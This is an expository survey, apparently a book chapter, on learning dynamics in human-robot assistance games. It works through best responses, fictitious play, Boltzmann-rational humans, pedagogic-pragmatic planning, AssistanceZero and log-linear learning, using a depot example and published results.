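Best responses do reach the optimum in some games. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, study games where each player picks a number on a continuous scale, and they start from a case that goes wrong. Two players choose x₁ and x₂ between −100 and 100, and both receive

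5 − |x₁ + x₂| − 0.1(x₁² + x₂²)

In one example, a person turns a heater up and a robot turns it down. Their payoff is higher when their changes cancel and lower the more they turn the dial. If neither turns it, at (0, 0), the payoff is 5. But if the person starts at 4, the robot's best response is −4, and the person's best response to that is 4 again, so the process stops with a payoff of 1.8.

If one player moves from 4 to 3, this saves 0.7 in dial costs but loses 1 because the changes no longer cancel. If both moved one unit toward zero, they would save 1.4 and lose nothing. Players can get stuck in the same way at every pair (t, −t) with t between −5 and 5. If one player starts at 10, the players end up at (5, −5), where the payoff is 0.

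The sharp corner in |x₁ + x₂| causes the problem. If we use (x₁ + x₂)² instead, which has no corner, the best response to any number is the negative of that number divided by 1.1. Starting from 4, the players choose −3.64, 3.31, −3.01 and so on, approaching 0.

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove a general version of the convergence result. Each player's payoff is a shared term plus a private term that depends only on that player's own choice. If the shared term is differentiable, alternating best responses converge to the only equilibrium, which maximizes the potential, even if the private terms are not differentiable. The proof also assumes that the payoff terms are concave, meaning that the value halfway between two points is at least the average of the values at those points, and it adds a small smooth penalty to make the maximum unique.

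Differentiability matters because the slope of a smooth surface in a diagonal direction is a combination of its slopes in each player's direction. So if neither player can move uphill alone, they can't move uphill together. Concavity then guarantees that such a point is the highest on the surface.

The depot's payoff is not concave. It is smooth when the players can randomize, but halfway between (b, y) and (c, z), where each player flips a coin between two policies, the average payoff is 4, which is lower than at either end. A smooth payoff alone therefore wouldn't have ensured that the players reached the best pair of policies.

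This paper models irrationality through the private terms. Players may misjudge their own gains and losses as described by prospect theory, a model of how people distort risks. The theorem still holds if the distorted terms are concave, but the players then maximize a potential that includes the distortions. For payoffs with corners, Krishnan K.S. and colleagues use a coordinator who adjusts all the choices together.

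### How long it takes

When two players take turns giving best responses, and change policy only for a strict gain, the human never returns to a policy she has left, because each new policy gives her a higher payoff after the robot's reply than the last one did. She can therefore change at most once for each policy she hasn't yet tried, which is twice at the depot. This limit can be very large, since five actions and ten goals already give her nearly ten million possible rules for choosing a single move.

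She might instead revise what she does under one goal at a time. The game then resembles one with a separate player for each goal, all sharing a payoff. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) constructs many-player games of this sort in which best responses can take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium from some starting points. The construction builds on the problem of splitting a network in two so that the links between the parts have the greatest total weight. Players who allow for a tiny chance of mistakes reach an equilibrium of the same games in polynomially many steps. The payoffs are specially built, and the theorem doesn't show that they arise when a person teaches a robot.

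For fictitious play, two players are enough. When Baudin and Laraki wrote in 2022, they knew of no result on its speed in common-payoff games, even without changing states. A year later Panageas and colleagues found games where it is extraordinarily slow. Their test case with four actions each looks like this:

| | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **h1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **h2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
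| **h3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **h4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is (h2, r3), which earns 7. Players who start at (h4, r1) and take turns best responding reach it in six changes, each of which raises the payoff by 1. Fictitious play makes the same six changes, but in rounds 2, 4, 11, 38, 174 and 990.

The delay arises because each switch has to outweigh all the experience before it. By round 174, the robot's record gives r2 815 points and r3 none. From then on, r3 would earn 7 points per round and r2 earns 6, so r3 gains one point per round and needs 816 rounds to pull ahead. For n actions, Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, which is about 1.4 billion at n = 10. Starting from a random pair doesn't help much, because the bad start has a probability of 1/n² and the average number of rounds is therefore still enormous.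 Until the last switch, the players' average behavior is not close to an equilibrium.

*On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) gives a more encouraging result for the continuous-time version of the process. In almost every potential game, and from almost every starting point, play converges at an exponential rate to an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. This is compatible with the slow examples because round n of fictitious play moves the averages by about 1/n. So n rounds correspond to roughly ln n units of continuous time, and 990 rounds are only about seven units. The exponential rate also describes only how quickly the error shrinks in the long run, so there can still be a long delay at the start.

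How much the players should remember depends on the game. In the four-action game, players who replied only to the last round would reach 7 after six rounds, even if both moved at once. At the depot, such players starting from (b, z) would earn 0 forever, while players with full memory would be earning 10 by the third round.

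## What changes when the human chooses noisily?

A person may know roughly which option is best and still pick another one now and then. If the robot plays R, a *Boltzmann-rational* human chooses each of her policies h with probability

P(h) ∝ exp(β U(h, R))

This formula is a special case of a choice rule that Luce published in 1959. The number β measures her rationality. If one option earns g more than another, she picks it exp(βg) times as often. At the depot, when the robot plays x, she earns 5 with b, 4 with a and 0 with c. With β = 1, she picks b about 2.7 times as often as a and 148 times as often as c. With β = 0.1, the ratios fall to 1.1 and 1.6, and with β = 0, she picks all three equally often.

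A value of β can be interpreted only alongside the payoffs. If the depot counted parcels in tens instead of hundreds, every payoff would be ten times larger, and β would have to be one tenth as large to produce the same behavior. The number of options also matters. If there were two equally useless ways to sort by destination, the human would give each the weight she now gives to c, so she would make that mistake more often.

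When both players choose this way, and each responds to the other's actual choice probabilities, the result is a *quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe it as replacing sharp best responses with smoothed ones while keeping the players' beliefs about each other correct. The quantal level-k player from the earlier section also chooses noisily, but her beliefs about her partner may be wrong. In the models below, only the human is noisy, and the robot still best responds.

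### A noisy reply can lower the payoff

Suppose the depot pair starts at (a, x) and earns 4. With β = 1, the human's noisy reply to x puts 27 percent on a, 73 percent on b and 0.5 percent on c, and earns 4.71 on average. That is less than the 5 she would get from always playing b, but more than 4, so it is an improving response. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 36, 40 and 24 percent, and she earns 3.43 on average, which is less than the 4 she started with.

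For a human who starts from a, the threshold is β = ln(4)/5, or about 0.28. Above it, her gains from choosing b outweigh her losses from choosing c. If she already plays b against y and earns 6, any noise lowers her expected payoff, which falls to 5.84 at β = 1. A Boltzmann-rational human therefore violates the improving-response condition whenever she starts from a best response that beats some other option, and the payoff chain no longer applies to her.

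### What still never falls

A different quantity does keep rising. The *entropy* of her policy H measures how evenly she spreads her choices:

S(H) = −Σ H(h) ln H(h)

It is 0 if she always does the same thing and ln m if she picks all m options equally often. A Boltzmann reply maximizes the sum

F(H, R) = U(H, R) + S(H)/β

This is because moving a little probability from one option to another can't change F at the maximum, so U(h, R) − ln H(h)/β must be the same for every option h. Solving for H(h) gives the Boltzmann formula. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, calls a policy that maximizes such a sum "soft optimal".

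The robot's best response raises U and leaves S alone, because the entropy depends only on the human's policy. If the two take turns, then:

F(Hₖ₊₁, Rₖ₊₁) ≥ F(Hₖ₊₁, Rₖ) ≥ F(Hₖ, Rₖ)

This is the payoff chain again, with F in place of U. At the depot it runs as follows.

| | Payoff, β = 1 | F, β = 1 | Payoff, β = 0.1 | F, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (a, x) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Human replies to x | 4.71 | 5.32 | 3.43 | 14.21 |
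| Robot switches to y | 5.17 | 5.78 | 3.47 | 14.25 |
| Human replies to y | 5.84 | 6.05 | 3.59 | 14.28 |

Neither player changes policy after the last row. With β = 0.1, F has more than tripled, but the pair gets fewer parcels out than at the start. The entropy term in F only describes how the human chooses, so nobody at the depot gains anything from it.

F still limits how far the payoff can fall. Since entropy lies between 0 and ln m, the payoff can never drop more than ln(m)/β below its starting value. With three options, this limit is 0.11 for β = 10, 1.1 for β = 1, and 11 for β = 0.1. The limit for β = 0.1 exceeds the whole range of payoffs at the depot, so it provides no guarantee.

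If the robot is also noisy, the same argument works with both players' entropies in the sum. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) defines this version for any number of players, with the potential in place of the common payoff. People also don't have to adopt the Boltzmann probabilities immediately. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004) let players drift toward higher payoffs with random errors, and found that this process is stable in every potential game. Noise can also help a pair leave a worse equilibrium. In the coordination game in *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026), play concentrates where the potential is highest as β grows.

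The guarantee may not hold when the human moves several times. To maximize total payoff plus entropy, she would have to value a future situation partly for how freely she could vary her choices there. The humans in the planning models below instead estimate each action's expected reward and then choose noisily, so F, summed over the whole task, can fall.

### Planning for a noisy human who expects to be understood

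A robot in an assistance game has to interpret noisy actions as well as put up with them. If the human reaches for the tomatoes, she may want soup, or she may have slipped. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out how a robot can plan for such a human when she also takes into account what it will learn from her. In their version she sees the robot's action each turn before choosing her own. The plan has four parts:

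1. For each possible goal θ, let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect if the world is in state s, the robot's belief about the goal is b, and the two take actions aᴴ and aᴿ. The human chooses aᴴ with probability proportional to exp(βQ).
2. The robot multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability that she would have taken that action under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to 1.
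3. The robot picks the action with the highest Q, averaged over its belief and over what she is likely to do.
4. Q itself equals the reward from this step plus the discounted Q expected at the next step, where the robot will hold its updated belief.

The human teaches because Q is higher when the robot understands what she wants, not because the model includes a separate rule for teaching. She can't see the robot's belief, so Fisac and colleagues assume she estimates it from the robot's behavior, and they count her estimation errors as part of the noise.

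The definitions are circular because her choice depends on Q, Q depends on how the robot will interpret her choice, and the robot's interpretation depends on how she chooses. The planner therefore has to find mutually consistent values at each step, working backward from the end of the task.

The walk on the grass is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that only the robot's guess counts, that a correct guess is worth 1, and that both rules are equally likely at first. Assume the robot takes grass to mean "allowed" and pavement to mean "forbidden". When grass is allowed, walking on it is then worth 1 and taking the pavement is worth 0, so with β = 1 she walks on the grass with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 percent. When it is forbidden, she takes the pavement with the same probability. A robot that expects this and sees her on the grass gives "allowed" a probability of 73 percent and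 guesses it, which matches the assumption. With β = 5, the guess is right 99.3 percent of the time.

The opposite code is equally self-consistent. If the robot took walking on the pavement to mean that the grass is allowed, the human would walk on the pavement to signal that, and on the grass to signal that it is forbidden, since this payoff doesn't penalize her for walking on forbidden grass. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people settle on whichever code seems most natural, but their method doesn't include that preference.

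The method was tested in a simulated kitchen. In one case the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She takes the same actions with a literal robot and a pragmatic one, including waiting on her second turn, but the two robots interpret them differently. The literal robot learns too little from the wait, and the meal fails. The pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

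With four recipes, equally likely at first, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

| Human's rationality | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the human is very noisy, because her mistakes obscure her signals. At moderate noise it helps a lot, and a teaching human with β = 5 does much better than a perfectly rational one who doesn't teach. In all of these runs, though, the robot knew β and which kind of human it had.

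### Planning without searching through the human's rules

Fisac and colleagues solved only small kitchen problems. The older method, which uses Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coordinator, was even slower because at every step it pairs each robot action with each possible rule for choosing the human's action based on the goal. With |Aᴴ| human actions, |Aᴿ| robot actions and |Θ| goals, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| pairs. In a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes as goals, each player has four actions (preparing one of the ingredients or waiting), so there are 4⁴ × 4 = 1,024 pairs.

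Malik and colleagues found that the planner can skip the human's rules. A robot plan σ consists of an action now and, for each thing the human might do, a plan v(aᴴ) for the rest of the task. The planner works backward, so it already knows what each of those later plans is worth in every state, where a state s now includes the goal. Write that worth as α. The human knows the goal, so the value of each of her actions follows directly:

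Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) α of plan v(aᴴ) in s′

Here T is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all s′. The planner doesn't have to try out every rule she might follow, since it can work out what she will do from these values. The worth of the whole plan is then

α of σ in s = R(s) + γ Σ π(aᴴ | Qᴴ) Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ)

where π gives the probability of each human action and the sum runs over her actions. For a rational human, π puts everything on the best action. For a noisy one it can be the Boltzmann formula, or any other rule that turns action values into probabilities, such as "take the best action nine times in ten and otherwise pick at random". The planner now chooses among |Aᴿ| actions per step, which in the kitchen means 4 instead of 1,024.

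With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a problem with six recipes in under half a second. Malik and colleagues also built the idea into approximate planners and solved a kitchen problem with about ten billion states.

The resulting plan is provably optimal when the human is rational. The proof doesn't extend to a noisy human, because a robot that gets better at rescuing her mistakes can lead her to make more of them. For example, a human with β = 0.5 who chooses between a good move worth 6 and a mistake worth 0 errs 4.7 percent of the time, and the pair averages 5.72. If the robot learns to rescue the mistake so that it is worth 2, she errs 11.9 percent of the time and the average falls to 5.52. The planner works backward and discards any later plan that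 another one beats in every state, so it always keeps the rescue, even though the pair would do better without it.

The method also requires the robot to know π. A robot that assumes β = 5 when the human has β = 1 will treat her mistakes as stronger evidence of what she wants than they are. Because π can depend only on the action values, it must give two actions of equal value the same probability, so it can't represent a habit or bias that favors one of them.

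### The cooking results of 2018

Malik and colleagues also looked at what happens when the robot has the wrong model. They paired four simulated humans with four robots, each of which had planned for one of those humans. A human was either literal or pedagogic, and either rational or Boltzmann-rational. These are the percentages of meals that came out right with three ingredients and four recipes:

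| Actual human | Robot expects rational pedagogic | Robot expects noisy pedagogic | Robot expects rational literal | Robot expects noisy literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational pedagogic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| noisy pedagogic | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| rational literal | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| noisy literal | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

The human's behavior affects success far more than the robot's model of her does. Noise lowers a pedagogic human's success rate by only a few percentage points with any of the robots, but it lowers a literal human's by between 18 and 39 points before rounding. The robot that expects a noisy literal human succeeds only 75 percent of the time with a pedagogic human, noisy or not, while the other three robots reach at least 96 percent. It does better than the others only with the noisy literal human, who succeeds 48 percent of the time with it and 36 or 41 percent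 with the robots that expect a pedagogic human.

Oddly, the rational literal human does better with a robot that expects a rational teacher (74 percent) than with the robot planned for her (70 percent). If the robot planned for her is her best response, no other robot can beat it on average, so the gap must come from chance or imperfect planning. Chance could easily explain it. Malik and colleagues report spreads of 0.46 and 0.45 for these figures, about what a single yes-or-no trial produces, and list no number of trials alongside them. A 4.5-point gap would need about 800 trials per pair to reach two standard errors. The 7-point gap between 48 and 41 percent would need about 350, and the gap between 48 and 36 percent about 120.

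Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, then took part in a small pilot. Each person cooked with both kinds of robot and knew which one expected to be taught. With two, three or four recipes the robots did about equally well, but with five the one that expected teaching did significantly better. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both. That would suggest people teach without being asked, although these participants had just heard that one of the robots was a "student".

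### Learning the noise from people

The kitchens have a handful of goals, but the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built for AssistanceZero has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many for any planner to list, and over 20,000 possible actions. Instead, a neural network uses the game so far to predict which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The assistant then searches ahead, sampling the human's moves from these predictions and averaging the reward over the houses she might want.

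This robot doesn't look for an equilibrium. Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human first and train the assistant to respond to it, which is a single robot step of the alternation. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the model. They compared eight:

- Two models learned to build houses alone by maximizing reward. One used an algorithm called PPO with a bonus for entropy, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. The other used AlphaZero, a method that plans by searching ahead.
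- Three models imitated recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. One learned from the sessions where they built alone, one from those where an experienced player helped, and one from both.
- Three models, called piKL, started from those imitations and searched for moves that earn more reward without straying far from what the imitation would do.

Boltzmann choice is closely related to piKL. Boltzmann choice maximizes payoff plus entropy, which is the same as maximizing payoff minus a penalty for departing from uniformly random choice. In piKL, the penalty is for departing from recorded human play.

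| Model | Cross-entropy with people building alone | House finished after 3 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (approximately Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. A score of 12.23 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 200,000, and 1.98 to about one in seven. The reward-based models build far too fast and predict people badly. The imitation models predict well but fall behind as their small errors add up. The piKL model predicts nearly as well as the imitation models and builds at close to a human pace.

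Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best. Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence against modeling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. It is good evidence against these two models, but the PPO model had a single noise setting and had learned to build houses efficiently on its own. A Boltzmann model fitted to the recordings might have done better, though it would still treat people's habits as random errors.

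The AssistanceZero assistant trained with the combined piKL model built about 26 percent of the house when partnered with that model, and cut the model's building actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. None of them worked with an assistant trained on a Boltzmann model, so the ranking of the human models is based on tests with simulated partners.

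## How can a pair reach the best joint policy instead of a worse equilibrium?

When the human and robot at the depot take turns improving their policies, they stop at (b, y), where they earn 6. They would earn 10 at (c, z), but if either moved toward it alone, their payoff would drop to 0. There are four known ways for a pair to move from a worse equilibrium like this to the best joint policy. One player can hold a policy fixed until the other adapts, the players can make occasional mistakes, they can reason about each other before acting, or they can both run learning programs designed for this purpose. These methods differ mainly in what they require of the human.

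### The robot commits first

Suppose the robot switches from y to z and keeps sorting by destination whatever the human does. Against z, the human earns 10 with c and nothing with a or b, so if she best responds, she switches to c and the pair earns 10 from then on. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds after seeing it.

The robot's switch to z is not a best response, since z earns 0 against b while y earns 6. The payoff chain therefore no longer applies, and the pair does worse before it does better. If the human needs n rounds to find c, the pair loses 6n, then gains 4 in every later round, and breaks even after another 1.5n rounds. If she plays b once more and then tries her other two policies in random order, n is 1 or 2, so the initial loss is 6 or 12.

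If later rewards count for less, the human has to find c sooner for the robot's commitment to be worthwhile. With a discount factor γ, committing beats staying at (b, y) only if 10γⁿ > 6, where n is the number of rounds she takes to find c. She has to find it within four rounds if γ = 0.9 and within fifty if γ = 0.99.

A human who meets only the improving-response condition may never find c. Once the robot plays z, she earns 0 with b, and no policy earns less, so the condition allows her to play b forever. The robot can limit the loss to 6m by going back to y after m rounds, but it can't know whether she was about to try c.

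The human could commit instead. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that in a game with common payoffs, either player would choose the best equilibrium when committing first. If she switches to c and stays there, the robot replies with z in the next round, so the pair gets a payoff of 0 for only one round. The pair loses less this way because the robot, unlike her, always best responds. But she has to know that (c, z) exists and deliberately break the improving-response condition.

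### Committing before knowing the goal

A robot can commit to its half of the best pair of policies only if it knows which pair is best. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a robot that doesn't know which pair is best. The robot knows how actions change the world but never sees the reward. At the start of each episode, it announces a policy. The human, who knows the goal, sees the policy and responds, and the robot observes her response.

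If the human best responds, each of her responses rules out some possible reward functions. The robot picks one at random from those under which all her responses so far would have been best, computes the best joint policy for it, and commits to its own half of that policy in the next episode. If the guess is correct, the pair earns the most any pair can, because the human's best response earns at least as much as playing the other half.

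Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average loss per episode goes to zero under two further assumptions. The human breaks ties at random, and whenever a wrong guess leads the robot to a worse joint policy, at least one of her best responses contradicts that guess. The depot doesn't meet the second assumption. Suppose the robot guesses that (c, z) is worth 5. It then believes that (b, y) is best and commits to y, and the human replies with b, as it expected. Even if the robot commits to z in another episode and she replies with c, a value of 5 would explain her reply as well as 10 does. The robot never rules out the wrong guess, so it keeps going back to y in some episodes.

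A robot learns more about the human's rewards if its policies change what she can do. In the Maze-Maker game, the two control a cart on a 7×7 grid with locked doors between the cells. At each step, the robot unlocks two doors and the human tries to move the cart through one. Only she knows the locations of the three rewards, which are worth 1, 2 and 3. Each robot policy amounts to a maze, and her path through one maze may rule out many reward locations that fit her path through another. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that one well-chosen policy would be enough to identify the reward function, up to its scale and zero point, if the robot could create any surroundings, an assumption they call very strong.

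In simulations with a best-responding partner, the robot's loss per episode fell substantially within a few episodes. A robot that had seen the partner's response to only one policy did much worse. The same pattern held when the partner was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 and the robot saw only her moves instead of her whole policy. The robot's estimate improved with repeated observation in one maze, though far less than when it watched her in new mazes. These results are averages over five and ten runs, with no human participants.

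Committing to its half of the best pair can be a mistake for the robot when the human is noisy. At the depot, z is still the better commitment when β = 0.1, since the human and robot average 5.76 with z and 3.59 with y. But if sorting by destination were worth 6.5 instead of 10, committing to z would earn only 3.18, even though (c, z) would still be the best pair. The robot would do better to commit to y, because a human who often errs loses less when the robot plays y.

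In longer tasks with a noisy human, the robot may have no policy that is best from every state. In the earlier example of the robot that rescues the human's mistakes, a rescue is best once she has made the mistake, but before she moves, the pair is better off if the robot's policy is not to rescue her. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that this can happen with Boltzmann-rational humans. It can also happen with a human who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. Planning backward from the end of a task requires a policy that is best from every state, so they offer only approximate methods for these humans.

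### Mistakes that lead to a better equilibrium

Noise lowers the pair's expected payoff in every round, but it can also move them from a worse equilibrium to the best joint policy. In *log-linear learning*, which Blume introduced in 1993, both players are noisy, including the robot. In each round, one randomly chosen player revises and the other repeats its previous action. The revising player uses the Boltzmann formula to choose an action, based on the payoff each action would earn against the partner's last action.

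In the long run, the pair spends time in each cell of the table in proportion to exp(β × payoff). For example, (b, y) pays 6 and (b, x) pays 5, and only the robot can move the pair between them. When the robot revises its action against b, it picks y with probability proportional to exp(6β) and x with probability proportional to exp(5β). Moves in the two directions therefore balance if the pair is at (b, y) exp(β) times as often as at (b, x). The same holds for any two cells in one row or column, so frequencies proportional to exp(β × payoff) do not change over time.

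At the depot, exp(10β) far exceeds the other weights unless β is small:

| β | Time at (c, z) | Time at (b, y) | Average payoff | Average wait to get from (b, y) to (c, z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 10% | 8.69 | 48 rounds |
| 1 | 97% | 2% | 9.87 | 630 rounds |
| 2 | 99.96% | 0.03% | 9.998 | 188,000 rounds |

The wait grows so quickly with β because one player has to choose an action that earns nothing. When the human revises against y, c has weight 1 and b has weight exp(6β). Even after she picks c, there is about an even chance that she revises again before the robot does and goes back to b. The total wait is about exp(6β) + exp(5β) + exp(4β) + exp(3β) rounds, with one term for each cell where both players sort by size. Raising β from 1 to 2 adds 0.12 to the long-run payoff and multiplies the wait by about 300.

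Waiting for noise to move the pair to (c, z) is slower than having the robot commit to z. With β = 1, the pair averages about 5.5 while it waits, so it loses roughly 320 in total before it reaches (c, z), compared with 6 or 12 when the robot commits. But waiting doesn't require anyone to know in advance that (c, z) is the outcome to aim for.

In *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) studied games where two players each choose between two actions and want to match. They found that the time play takes to approach its long-run frequencies grows exponentially with β. By measuring how rarely the players pass through the cells between the two equilibria, they proved that no better bound is possible. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) extended the analysis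 to all potential games, where the time is at most exponential in β and reaches that bound in some games. If every player has an action that is best whatever the others do, the time has an upper bound that doesn't depend on β, but nobody at the depot has such an action.

*Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) gave the first general bound on how soon such players get close to the best payoff. It holds for every potential game with at least four actions per player. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the number of rounds grows as exp(4β) times the square of the number of players, the fifth power of the number of actions, and some smaller factors. Under this scaling, β = 1 at the depot becomes β = 10, and exp(40) is more than 10¹⁷. The actual wait at the depot is 630 rounds, so a particular game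 can be much faster than the worst case.

Maddux and colleagues also find that β has to rise with the logarithm of the number of action combinations. Suppose the human at the depot had ten million more policies that earned nothing, as she might with complete rules for ten goals. A pair with β = 1 would then spend only 0.07 percent of its time at (c, z), because she would choose one of the many useless policies more often than the good one, even though each is unlikely. She would need a β of about 2 for the pair to be at (c, z) more than 90 percent of the time.

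The learning rule can vary somewhat. Maddux and colleagues prove similar guarantees for players who see the payoffs of only two actions per round, and for players whose payoff estimates contain small errors. Players also don't have to take strict turns. In *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games*, Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2024) describe players who each revise with some probability in every round, independently of the others. The smaller that probability, the less often two players revise at once, and the closer the long-run frequencies come to those in the table. Donmez and colleagues also show that when players revise one at a time, noise reduces the average payoff below the best by at most the logarithm of the number of cells, divided by β. With nine cells and β = 1, this limit is 2.2, while the actual shortfall is 0.13.

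This can work with a robot that isn't noisy, but only if the robot responds to the human's last action. Suppose it always gives its best reply to whatever she just did, and she has β = 1. Sooner or later she tries c by mistake, the robot follows with z, and she then finds that c earns 10. Starting from (b, y), this takes about 400 of her choices on average, and after that the pair sorts by destination about 97 percent of the time. A robot that best responds to her overall policy would do worse in the long run, because she picks c against y only about once in 400 choices, and the robot would treat those choices as slips and stay with y.

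The pair can reach the best joint policy only if the human keeps making mistakes that lead toward it. The Boltzmann formula gives every action some probability, but a person who never thinks of sorting by destination won't make a mistake that leads her to do so.

### One round of reasoning about a hidden goal

At the depot, the players can get stuck in the worse equilibrium because neither knows what the other is about to do. In the assistance games of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the robot sees the human's move before it chooses its own. If the depot robot could do this, it would answer b with y and c with z, and a human who knew that would choose c. The remaining risk is that the robot misunderstands the goal.

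Their starting point is how much a literal robot can learn from a perfectly rational human who doesn't teach. Suppose one action is best under two goals. Under her true goal, k actions are equally good, and under the other goal m are, where m is at least k. She picks each of the good actions equally often, so she takes this one with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. If the robot gave her goal a prior probability b, its new belief is

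mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

This is always less than 1, however rational she is. If k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing. The block-building game has k = 1 and m = 2, which gives the earlier ceiling of 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, that ceiling is too low for the literal robot to help her.

One more round of reasoning removes the ceiling. The robot imagines a pedagogic human who responds to a slightly noisy literal robot. Take b = 0.2, so that the literal robot's belief after a side block is only 1/3, and let the literal robot choose with β = 1. It then places its own block at the side 34 percent of the time after seeing a side block. After seeing a block on top, it places its own on top 12 percent of the time. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, which gives the human these average payoffs:

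| Her goal | She places a block at the side | She places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| both at the side | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| one at the side, one on top | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A perfectly rational human therefore chooses the side under one goal and the top under the other. When she chooses the side, the pragmatic robot uses the same table to infer that she wants both blocks there, with probability 1 instead of 1/3. It then adds the second side block, as she wanted. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot *corrigible* because she can steer it to her goal whatever it believed at first.

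The noise breaks the tie described earlier, because without it each row of the table would contain two equal numbers. A small amount of noise makes them differ only slightly. If the imagined literal robot has β = 10, its reply hardly ever changes, and each human gains only about 0.0025 by choosing the informative move. A human would need a β of about 1,800 to choose it 99 percent of the time. With the noisier literal robot in the table, about 10 is enough. More generally, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, the human's β has to grow exponentially with the imagined robot's β for her signal to stay clear.

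Their theorem that one round of reasoning is enough applies to *action-separable* games, which meet two conditions. First, every goal must have at least one best action for the teaching human, and none of these actions may be best under another goal. Second, after any of these actions, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Under these conditions, a perfectly rational teaching human picks an action that is best under her goal and under no other, so the robot becomes certain of the goal. From then on, it can act as if it had known the goal all along. Because teaching loses no reward, the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair could. No pair can do better under any goal, so the two policies are jointly optimal, and neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This holds however long the remaining task is, because a single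 action removes all the robot's uncertainty about the goal.

The walk on the grass meets both conditions if only the robot's guess counts. She walks on the grass when it is allowed and on the pavement when it is forbidden, and she loses nothing by either choice. The office-supplies game doesn't meet them, because she has only three actions for a continuous range of goals and may have to give up 0.02 to teach the robot.

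Starting from the literal human also helps the players choose the same code. In the grass game, the opposite code, where pavement means "allowed", is also self-consistent. But a literal human never walks on forbidden grass, so players who start from her both take grass to mean "allowed". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this to a *focal point*, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out, such as meeting at noon.

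Their algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable before relying on the result. It computes the literal robot's reply to each human action, finds the teaching human's best actions for each goal, and reports failure if two goals share a best action or if teaching would reduce the reward. The computation grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. This is about as much as planning for a known goal requires, and far less than searching through all the robot's possible beliefs for an optimal pair of policies.

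The theorem requires a nearly perfect human. In the example with b = 0.2 and the noisier literal robot, suppose the real human has β = 1. She places a block at the side 71 percent of the time if she wants both blocks there and 39 percent of the time otherwise. After she places a block at the side, the pragmatic robot assigns a probability of 31 percent to her wanting both there, which is too low for it to help her. That probability exceeds one half only if her β is above about 2.7.

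Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that one round doesn't generally produce an optimal pair. If one action is best for several goals, the robot can only narrow down the possible goals. They leave a procedure with more steps to future work. They checked their results by calculation in the block-building game with two goals, and excluded odd moves such as placing a block far from the structure. They didn't test the method with people.

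### Two learning programs

The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues for repeated games with changing goals don't require every goal to have its own signal. To measure how well the pair does, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define *assistance regret*:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the pair received)

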